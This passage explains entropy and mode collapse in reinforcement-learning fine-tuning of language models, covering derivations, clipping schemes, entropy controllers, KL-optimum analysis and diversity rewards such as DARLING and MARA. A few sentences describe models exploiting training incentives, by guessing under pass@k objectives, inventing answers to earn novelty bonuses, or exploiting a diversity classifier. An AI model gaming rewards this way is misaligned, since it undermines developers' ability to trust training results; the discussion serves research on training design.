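The sum is a covariance because the average of $\log \pi_a$ is $-H$. Entropy therefore falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. Under the policy gradient, each logit moves by its probability times its advantage, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$, so

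$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi_a,\; \pi_a A_a\big)$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80. If only the 70% token leads to a correct answer, its advantage is +0.3, the other two tokens each have an advantage of −0.7, and entropy falls by $0.099\eta$. If only the 10% token leads to a correct answer, entropy rises by $0.032\eta$. Reinforcing a rare token can therefore increase entropy, but here the increase is a third as large as the decrease from reinforcing the most likely token.

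A competent model's high-probability choices are also right more often than its low-probability ones. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled that of the measured fall in entropy. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was better justified, than on hard ones.

This derivation assumes that each logit can be adjusted separately, although in a real network they all depend on shared weights. Li, Wang and colleagues drop that assumption in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026). They prove that, for rollouts with high enough probability under the model, a positive advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. The two effects did not cancel in their runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, even though GRPO's advantages sum to zero. Rollouts with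 positive advantages consistently had higher probability under the model, and they dominated the change in entropy.

### The entropy-reward law

Cui and colleagues found that one curve fits the relationship between the validation score $R$ and entropy $H$ in their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. The score reaches its ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy is zero. A model whose entropy falls from 0.5 to zero gains $0.65a$, 84% of it by the time entropy reaches 0.1.

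For the Qwen2.5 models, the constants were fitted to the first 36 training steps and used to predict the next 200. The predicted final scores were off by about 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Three reinforcement-learning algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the constants also changed smoothly with model size, so small models might help predict the results of larger ones.

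Such a close fit does not show that losing entropy causes the score to rise. When nothing is done to preserve entropy, it falls steadily during training while the score climbs, and a smooth curve can connect the two whatever the cause. Cui and colleagues don't present the law as universal, and they note that researchers using other models or off-policy data have seen different patterns. Their own remedies, described below, kept entropy more than ten times as high as in plain GRPO and still produced better scores, which is inconsistent with the law under its original constants.

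*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a later comparison of several training methods, also found that the methods' final scores did not follow the same order as their entropy. The law is therefore best understood as a forecast of a plain run from its early steps. The ceiling applies to that training recipe, not to reinforcement learning in general.

### The effect of a single token

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, asked what happens when an update changes the logit of just one token. If the logit of token $k$, which has probability $p_k$, rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then

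$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\,p_k\,(H + \log p_k)$$

Rewarding a token lowers the entropy $H$ if the token's probability $p_k$ is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if $p_k$ is below. Penalizing the token has the opposite effect. In the three-token example, the threshold $e^{-H}$ is 0.45, so only the 70% token lowers entropy when rewarded.

A real GRPO update on one sampled token also moves the other logits at that position. With $S_i = p_i(H + \log p_i)$, the change becomes

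$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate times the advantage and the clipping ratio. With on-policy sampling, the expression in brackets averages zero. Entropy therefore drifts downwards only because this expression is correlated with the advantage. The formula needs the advantage of the sampled token alone, whereas the covariance formula also involves tokens that the model never tried.

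Wang and colleagues checked the threshold by blocking some of the updates from rewarded rollouts. Entropy rose uncontrollably when they blocked updates on tokens above the threshold, and kept falling when they blocked updates on tokens below it. They then built a filter that excludes tokens whose score $S$ is unusually far from the batch average, and applied it mainly to rollouts with negative advantages.

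| Model and method | AIME 2024, average | AIME 2024, pass@32 | AIME 2025, average | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 16.9% | 50.0% | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| Same model, with the filter | 19.7% | 56.7% | 16.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.5% | 66.3% | 17.6% | 50.0% |
| Same model, with the filter | 23.3% | 66.7% | 20.6% | 56.7% |

Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.7 points in pass@32 means two more problems solved. On a separate set of 500 problems, which gives firmer evidence, average accuracy rose from 48.0% to 49.7% for the smaller model and from 53.0% to 60.4% for the larger one. The filter also reduced the number of problems that the smaller model always or never solved, so more groups could provide a training signal.

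### Sampling temperature

The simplest way to get more varied rollouts is to raise the sampling temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1% at temperature 1, the unlikely one has a 4.5% chance at temperature 1.5. The share of 16-rollout groups that contain it rises from 15% to 52%.

Raising the sampling temperature makes token choices more random at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. Consider a 1,000-token answer in which, at temperature 1, the model picks the right token 99.9% of the time at each position, with a single wrong alternative. It completes the answer without an error 37% of the time. At temperature 1.5, the chance falls to about 1 in 21,000. Real models can correct some errors, but a high temperature can still spoil more solutions than it helps the model find.

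Raising the temperature also does not change the logits. If training keeps widening the gap between two tokens' logits, the developer has to keep raising the temperature to sample the less likely token. Unless the training software applies the same temperature when it computes probabilities, the rollouts come from a different distribution than the one the optimiser updates.

### Entropy bonuses

An *entropy bonus* adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective, where $\alpha$ is now the size of the bonus. This rewards keeping the probabilities spread out. The right size is hard to find. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve the score over other methods. A KL penalty also kept entropy steady but lowered the score.

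The bonus rewards any spread in probability, whether the extra probability goes to a promising method or to nonsense. A model that chose evenly among 128,000 tokens would have the highest possible entropy, about 11.8 nats, but would write gibberish.

Adjusting the coefficient during training helps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that keeps entropy above a threshold, such as the model's entropy before training. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues tested an adaptive bonus on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. Qwen3-32B completed 71% of the standard test tasks after training with the bonus, compared with 67% after plain GRPO. Computing the bonus exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary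 at every position, which took so much memory that the researchers had to move these runs to larger GPUs.

### Raising the upper clip

Clipping can worsen entropy collapse because it limits how quickly unlikely tokens can gain probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% stops contributing to the update once it passes 1.2%, while tokens that are already very likely never reach their limit.

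*DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, a change called *clip-higher*. The 1% token can now reach 1.28% before it stops contributing, and the difference compounds over successive rounds of sampling. A token that rose exactly to its limit in each round would need 22 rounds to get from 1% to 50% under the usual limit and 16 under the raised one. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 20% because loosening it could let training push unlikely tokens down to zero.

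In the DAPO experiments, tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%. By the single-token threshold, rewarding such tokens usually raises entropy, so a tight upper limit removes many of the updates that would counteract the collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that with random rewards, under certain conditions, clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it.

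Clip-higher clearly raised entropy in the DAPO run, but it improved the AIME score only from 36 to 38. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes a prolonged training run, also reports that clip-higher helped preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues found that it helped early on but became unstable later. When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on AppWorld with DAPO's clipping, entropy roughly quadrupled.

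The outcome can even depend on how the software rounds numbers. Many training programs store log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called BF16. Petrenko and colleagues show that this rounding makes the clipping ratio slightly too large on average, so tokens reach the upper limit too early and the lower one too late. The rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but when the researchers removed it and switched to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision, a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B went from entropy collapse to a rapid rise in entropy. Some earlier reports of collapse may therefore have been software artefacts.

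### Limiting the tokens that matter most

A small number of tokens cause most of the fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues gave each token in a batch a score equal to

$$(\log \pi - \text{batch average of} \log \pi) \times (A - \text{batch average of } A)$$

The average of these scores is the covariance between log-probability and advantage. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The researchers developed two methods that restrict only these high-scoring tokens.

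*Clip-Cov* randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch (one token in 5,000), and leaves them out of the update. *KL-Cov* takes the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model, and adds a penalty for moving their probabilities away from what they were at the time of sampling.

| Method | 7B model, average of seven tests | 32B model, average of seven tests | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, AIME 2025 |
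|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

KL-Cov also gave steadier entropy curves than Clip-Cov, which can be fragile in long runs. In a later test by Li and colleagues, a model trained with Clip-Cov reached 79.7% on MATH-500 after 300,000 training samples, then fell to 77.5% as entropy exploded.

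*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a much worse failure, in which a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every rollout failed, most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov had few tokens to act on. Clip-Cov also gave the best average accuracy among the study's 3B models, so it can work well until something else goes wrong. The practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Clip-Cov but says that it slows some collapses without stopping them.

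### Steering towards a target

Petrenko and colleagues developed two methods that respond to changes in entropy to keep it near its level in the first round of training.

*REPO* (Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization) changes the advantage of each token according to its probability. In the version they tested most, REPO-R, the new advantage is

$$A' = A - \zeta\,|A|\,\log \pi$$

REPO with $\zeta = 0.05$ increases a rewarded token's advantage by 23% if the token has a probability of 1%, but by only 0.5% if it has a probability of 90%. If the 1% token is penalised instead, its penalty shrinks by 23%. A controller doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is below the target and halves it when entropy is above. If entropy stays too high, $\zeta$ becomes negative, which reverses the effect. REPO needs only the probability of the sampled token, so it avoids the extra memory that an exact entropy bonus requires.

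*ADAPO* (Adaptive DAPO) instead adjusts the upper clip limit, which starts at 28%. After each round, it multiplies the limit by 1.05 if entropy is too low or by 0.95 if entropy is too high, keeping it between 20% and 32%.

The researchers compared these methods on AppWorld and AIME, with three runs per method. They also included RLOO, a strictly on-policy method that makes one update per batch of rollouts, so it involves no clipping. The entropy figures compare the best checkpoint with the starting model.

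| Method, with Qwen3-32B | AppWorld score | AppWorld entropy | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| REPO-R | 73% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| DAPO | 73% | +298% | 43% | +519% |
| ADAPO | 78% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
| RLOO | 77% | −36% | 53% | +28% |

On AppWorld, all the methods that preserved entropy beat GRPO. REPO-R's entropy came close to its target, but ADAPO's doubled. On AIME, the ranking was reversed, and methods whose entropy rose more scored lower. RLOO did well on both tests, although it lost a third of its entropy on AppWorld. It usually retains more entropy than GRPO because it does not reuse the same rollouts for several updates. But with the older Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld, RLOO's entropy collapsed while that of a close relative of GRPO did not.

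### Choosing the whole curve

A fixed entropy target may be wrong for a long training run. *EntroPIC* (2025) holds entropy steady by adjusting the weights of successful and failed rollouts. Li and colleagues' *Entrocraft* lets developers choose how entropy should change during training.

Entrocraft checks entropy before each update and compares it with a chosen range. If entropy is too low, it drops all rollouts with positive advantages, so the model learns only from its failures. If entropy is too high, it drops the rollouts with negative advantages. If entropy is within the range, it keeps all rollouts.

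With a constant entropy target of 0.5, training became unstable after 200,000 samples. As the model improved, it produced few failures, so each attempt to raise entropy depended on a handful of rollouts. A target range that fell linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 avoided this problem and worked slightly better than one that fell along a cosine curve.

| Method, with Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500, 100,000 samples | MATH-500, 400,000 samples | AIME 2025, 100,000 samples | AIME 2025, 400,000 samples |
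|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 76.0% | 78.8% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 76.5% | 77.5% | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

The final advantage over the best alternative is about one percentage point, much smaller than the advantage over GRPO on AIME. The filter also has a serious drawback for hard problems, because when entropy is too low it discards every correct rollout, even the only one in a group of 16, which the developer most wants to reinforce. That rollout may contain unlikely tokens, and reinforcing them would have raised entropy.

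### When lower entropy raises scores

Entrocraft's best schedule lowers entropy by design, and other methods go further. Petrenko and colleagues describe earlier work that improved accuracy without telling the model which answers were right, by training it only to minimise its own entropy or to agree with the majority of its own answers. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, and its 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500.

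Suppose that for 60% of problems, a model's most common answer is right and appears in 60% of samples. For the other 40%, the right answer appears in only 20% of samples, behind a more common wrong answer. The model has a pass@1 of 44% and a pass@16 of about 99%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, pass@1 rises to 60%, but pass@16 falls to 60%. The model has become more accurate without learning anything new, and it can no longer produce the right answer to the other 40% of problems.

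Minimising entropy therefore helps when the model's most likely choices are mostly right and the developer wants one good answer, but it does harm when the model has yet to find the solution. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had already trained heavily on AIME-style problems and mainly needed more consistency, whereas AppWorld required them to discover new abilities. On AIME, scores peaked very early in training. The researchers also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which favours compact reasoning, and chose the AIME checkpoints by their test scores, so the small differences in AIME results call for caution.

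Low entropy can also hurt later training. When Qwen3-8B was trained on one of the two tasks and then on the other, models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task. Models first trained with DAPO or REPO began the second stage with more entropy and learned more. Timing also matters within a single run, as runs with low entropy throughout ended with lower scores, while a drop in the last few steps made little difference. This fits Entrocraft's results, since a model can explore while there is still time to learn from what it finds, then sample less randomly towards the end.

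### Different words and different ideas

High entropy is only useful if it leads to different solutions, and average entropy per token doesn't measure whether it does. One model might choose evenly between algebra and geometry at the start of a 1,000-token solution and then have no further choices to make. Its average entropy would be 0.0007. Another might always use algebra but choose evenly between two synonyms at 50 points. Its average entropy would be 0.035, 50 times as high.

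Some uncertain tokens mark real choices in the reasoning. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that high entropy tends to coincide with exploratory steps, including words that determine or connect the stages of an argument. But a token can be uncertain without being a choice between lines of reasoning, and making more tokens uncertain doesn't necessarily create more such choices. In the *DAPO* experiments, entropy rose when very long answers filled up with gibberish and repeated words. *DAPO* reduced this by giving every token in a batch equal weight, so that long bad answers received their full share of the penalty.

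The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, DAPO gave the 7B model its best single-answer score on MATH-500, 77.2%, but KL-Cov had a higher pass@64, 94.0% compared with DAPO's 92.6%. Cui and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the entropy level their methods produced and the final score, and left open whether a best level exists.

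A falling entropy curve therefore warrants a closer look, but it does not prove that training has gone wrong. If validation accuracy is rising and many groups still contain both successes and failures, the model may just be dropping bad options. If pass@k is falling and the scores within most groups are identical, the model is probably losing solutions it could have learned from. A steady curve does not rule out mode collapse, because a model can keep varying its wording after its answers have narrowed to a few types.

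## Keeping whole answers varied

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct four times where to look first for a new leather wallet. It answered Amazon each time, although many other shops would have been equally good answers. This is mode collapse, in which whole answers narrow to a few types even though others are just as good. It can happen even when token entropy stays steady.

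The narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even spread over several options, the same option came up in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the favoured option's logit was more than 14 above its rival's, which means odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

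### The optimum under a KL penalty

Part of the explanation lies in what the training objective favours. For a single prompt, the reward with a KL penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

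Now define a distribution $\pi^\star$ by multiplying each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^\star(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star)$$

The first term of $J$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^\star$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^\star$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. It also notes that maximising reward without the penalty makes the policy collapse.

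Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^\star(y_1)}{\pi^\star(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives one good answer with probability 9% and another with probability 1%. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

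| Reward of the 9% answer | Reward of the 1% answer | Odds at the optimum, first to second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 9 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 198,000 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 to 2,400 |
| 0.978 | 1.0 | 1 to 1 |

The two answers end up equally likely only if the rarer one's reward is 0.022 higher. A slightly larger or smaller gap makes one answer much more likely than the other, and a reward model's scores for two equally good stories can easily differ by more than 0.022.

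If the two good answers earn equal rewards, their original ratio of 9 to 1 stays the same at any value of $\beta$. If all other answers earn nothing, the two good answers have probabilities of about 90% and 10% at the optimum. The rarer one then appears in 81% of groups of 16, up from 15% before training.

### How much of the collapse is built in

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that common settings make the best policy narrow even with unlimited computation. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by more than $10^{43}$. When rewards are equal, no value of $\beta$ makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

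Using the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers, does not help the rare answer either, although many practitioners expect it to cover all the good answers. The optimal policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so equally rewarded answers again keep the ratio they had under the reference model.

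*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof relies on the fact that $\pi^\star$ gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce, but an answer with probability $10^{-43}$ will almost never be sampled.

The argument from unequal rewards is strong. The argument from equal rewards explains why an imbalance persists, but not why it grows, as it does in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended with a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. The optimum would have kept both numbers in their original ratio, so these runs narrowed further than the objective required. Chance in sampling can account for this extra narrowing, together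 with the more common answer being reinforced more often, since a weak penalty does little to pull the policy back.

In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) provide cleaner evidence that the algorithm matters. They tested GRPO on a choice among 50 options whose advantages formed three peaks, using a KL penalty under which the best policy covers all three. GRPO still concentrated on one option. This is evidence against the claim, in the revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the objective causes the collapse regardless of the algorithm. A developer may need to change both the objective and the algorithm.

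### Early measurements with human feedback

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss of variety in models that summarise Reddit posts. It compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which PPO trains the model against a reward model fitted to human preferences. Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

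RLHF produced better summaries but much less variety. When the comparison was repeated with OPT models, the largest tested had 6.7 billion parameters. Its summaries of the same post scored 0.79 on a measure of distinct word sequences after supervised fine-tuning, but only 0.07 after RLHF. On a measure of differences in meaning, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. Summaries of different posts remained about as varied as before, so the model was still responding to its input.

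In theory, a stronger KL penalty should bring the policy closer to the more varied reference model. In these experiments, it reduced variety further and generally made the summaries worse. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in initial tests on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suited short texts.

Supervised fine-tuning itself affects variety, so it is not a neutral baseline. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that it can leave a model less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) and the summarisation results both suggest measuring variety after each training stage, because supervised and reward-based tuning affect it differently.

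### Why typical answers score higher

Human judges may add to the narrowing by preferring text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and model the learned reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus noise, where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

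$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Without the bias, two equally useful answers keep their ratio of 9 to 1. If $\alpha = \beta$, the bias squares the ratio to 81 to 1, and if $\alpha = 2\beta$, it cubes it to 729 to 1. A small bias can therefore turn an existing imbalance into a collapse, even when the reward model fits the judges' preferences perfectly.

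To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and some of the more probable ones may have been clearer. The estimates also use average log-probability per token, so they do not give the exponent for a real training run.

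*Verbalized Sampling* suggests a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as asking directly. For jokes, the variety score rose from 30.0 to 62.5, but asking for five jokes without probabilities also raised it to 58.8. These results suggest that much of the variety survives in the model but ordinary prompts don't bring it out.

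Developers could collect varied rollouts this way, but as with hints, the gains would have to carry over to ordinary prompts. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other remedies that change the training data, either by including many valid answers to the same prompt or by favouring rare answers among the good ones.

### Training on pass@k

A developer can also make pass@k itself the training objective. If $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, the objective and its gradient are

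$$J_k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \nabla J_k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

With $k = 8$, the factor multiplying $\nabla p$ is 7.5 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 0.06 at 50%, and less than one millionth at 90%. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

In a group of $n$ rollouts with $c$ correct ones, a correct rollout matters only if $k-1$ others drawn from the group would all have failed. Its credit is the chance of that happening:

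$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

For $n = 8$ and $k = 4$, a single correct rollout gets a credit of 1, and two correct rollouts get 0.57 each. If six or more of the eight are correct, none of them gets any credit.

This objective does not directly reward different solutions to the same problem. The gradient for one problem has the same direction as in ordinary training, because both objectives rise whenever $p$ rises. Variety becomes useful when the model can't distinguish which approach a problem needs. Suppose that algebra always solves 60% of problems and geometry always solves the other 40%, but the model can't distinguish the two kinds. Always using algebra gives the best pass@1, 60%. Using algebra about 51% of the time and geometry otherwise gives the best pass@8, 99.6%, but lowers pass@1 to 50%.

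A model can also exploit the same incentive by guessing. On questions with four options, random guessing has a pass@8 of 90%, compared with 80% for a model that always gives its best answer and is right 80% of the time. Training on pass@k therefore works best where guesses are unlikely to succeed, as with long programs that must pass thorough tests, and where someone can check the attempts before using one.

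### Rewarding differences in meaning

For open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues reward answers that differ in meaning from the rest of the group. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier to sort each group's answers into clusters that say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity $d_i$ is the share of the other answers that fall outside its cluster, and its reward is

$$r'_i = r_i \times d_i$$

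where $d_i$ is rescaled if necessary to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that six of eight jokes use the same pun and have a quality score of 0.8, while the other two are unique and score 0.6. Each of the six differs from two of the other seven, so its reward falls to $0.8 \times 2/7 = 0.23$. The unique jokes keep their 0.6. Multiplying the scores means that an answer with no quality earns nothing, however unusual it is.

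The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt and scoring their quality with a reward model. They compared DARLING with GRPO, a version of GRPO that gives unlikely answers a higher reward, and DivPO, which trains on pairs of the most unusual good answer and the least unusual poor one.

| Training method | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Creative writing rating | Distinct answers |
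|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, DARLING had a win rate of 80.4%, compared with 73.3% for GRPO, and increased the number of distinct answers from 2.31 to 4.26. It also improved pass@1 and pass@k for two Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the gains in quality to broader exploration during training.

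The count of distinct answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from NoveltyBench, and Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on the same human labels as the benchmark's own classifier. A model that learned to exploit mistakes in DARLING's classifier could therefore also do well on the benchmark. The wallet question shows a milder problem. After DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter model suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. It justified each choice at length, although the user had asked for a single suggestion without the reasoning. Li and colleagues count the different reasons for the two Bellroy answers as meaningful variety, but a shopper would still have only three brands to consider.

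### Bonuses for rare and unfamiliar answers

Instead of comparing meanings, a program can give rare answers extra reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes *inverse probability scaling*, which divides an outcome's reward by its probability:

$$r'(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\pi(o)}$$

In the earlier example, where the 9% and 1% answers both earn 1 and everything else earns 0, ordinary training pushes their logits up by 0.081 and 0.009. With the scaled rewards, treated as constants during the update, the pushes are 0.82 and 0.98. Training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, so the two answers end at 50% each. A KL penalty is then not needed to prevent collapse, though it can still keep the model close to its starting point.

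Probabilities proportional to reward are a poor target when bad answers earn partial credit. If one excellent answer scores 1 and a thousand mediocre ones score 0.1 each, the mediocre answers together get 99% of the probability. The scaling can also make training unstable, because it multiplies the reward for a one-in-10,000 outcome by 10,000 whenever that outcome appears.

GX-Chen and colleagues limit the bonus to answers above a quality threshold. Their method, MARA, takes the good answer $z$ with the highest reference probability as an anchor, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

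$$r'(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

At $\beta = 0.01$, the 1% answer gets a reward of 1.022 instead of 1, just enough to make it as likely as the 9% answer at the optimum. In the test with 1 and 2, the model learned to write both numbers about equally often in many runs with MARA.

The evidence from realistic tasks is less clear. On creative prompts, the better version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, but it did not improve on a measure of differences in meaning. In one drug-design task, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules (6,834, up from 6,569) but fewer structurally distinct ones (59, down from 67). In a second task, the structural counts were nearly equal.

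MARA gives every good text the same target probability, but one idea can be worded in many ways. If one solution has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first gets 99% of the probability. Long answers also have an advantage because there are more ways to write them.

*Count bonuses* favour outcomes that have appeared less often, typically by adding $c/\sqrt{N(o)}$ to the reward, where $N(o)$ is the number of times outcome $o$ has appeared. With $c = 0.1$, the bonus is 0.1 the first time and 0.01 the hundredth. Count bonuses are a form of *intrinsic motivation*, a reward for exploring that does not depend on success at the task. Yang and colleagues list intrinsic motivation among the main approaches to exploration.

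Most long answers are unique, so a bonus for new answers is useless if it counts exact texts. Counting final answers instead is easy in mathematics, but once the model has found the only correct answer, every new one is wrong, and the model could keep earning the bonus by inventing numbers. The bonus is therefore most useful before the first success, and the developer should reduce it afterwards.

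A bonus for unfamiliar representations avoids exact counting. The network turns each answer into a list of numbers $\phi(y)$ that describes its internal activity, and the bonus is

$$b(y) = \sqrt{\phi(y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(y)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over earlier answers, usually with a small constant added to its diagonal. If 99 earlier answers lie along one direction and only one lies along another, a new answer of the same size gets a bonus of about 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The formula thus extends the count bonus to answers that are similar but not identical. It still can't distinguish a new proof from an odd sequence of symbols that happens to produce unusual activity, so the developer has to check that unfamiliar answers are also good.

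### Matching a distribution

FlowRL and LAD replace reward maximisation with an explicit target distribution. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{b\,\hat r(y)}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward, normalised within the group as in GRPO, and $b = 15$ sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. A small extra network estimates the normalising constant $Z$. Training then minimises

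$$\left(\log Z + \frac{\log \pi(y)}{|y|} - b\,\hat r(y) - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{|y|}\right)^2$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens.

The target has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with $b$ in place of $1/\beta$. Equally rewarded answers of the same length therefore keep their original probability ratio. Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by length to prevent exploding gradients, but not the reward. For answers of 1,000 tokens, this multiplies the effect of a reward gap on the log-odds by 1,000, so the practical target is much sharper than the one in the simple formula.

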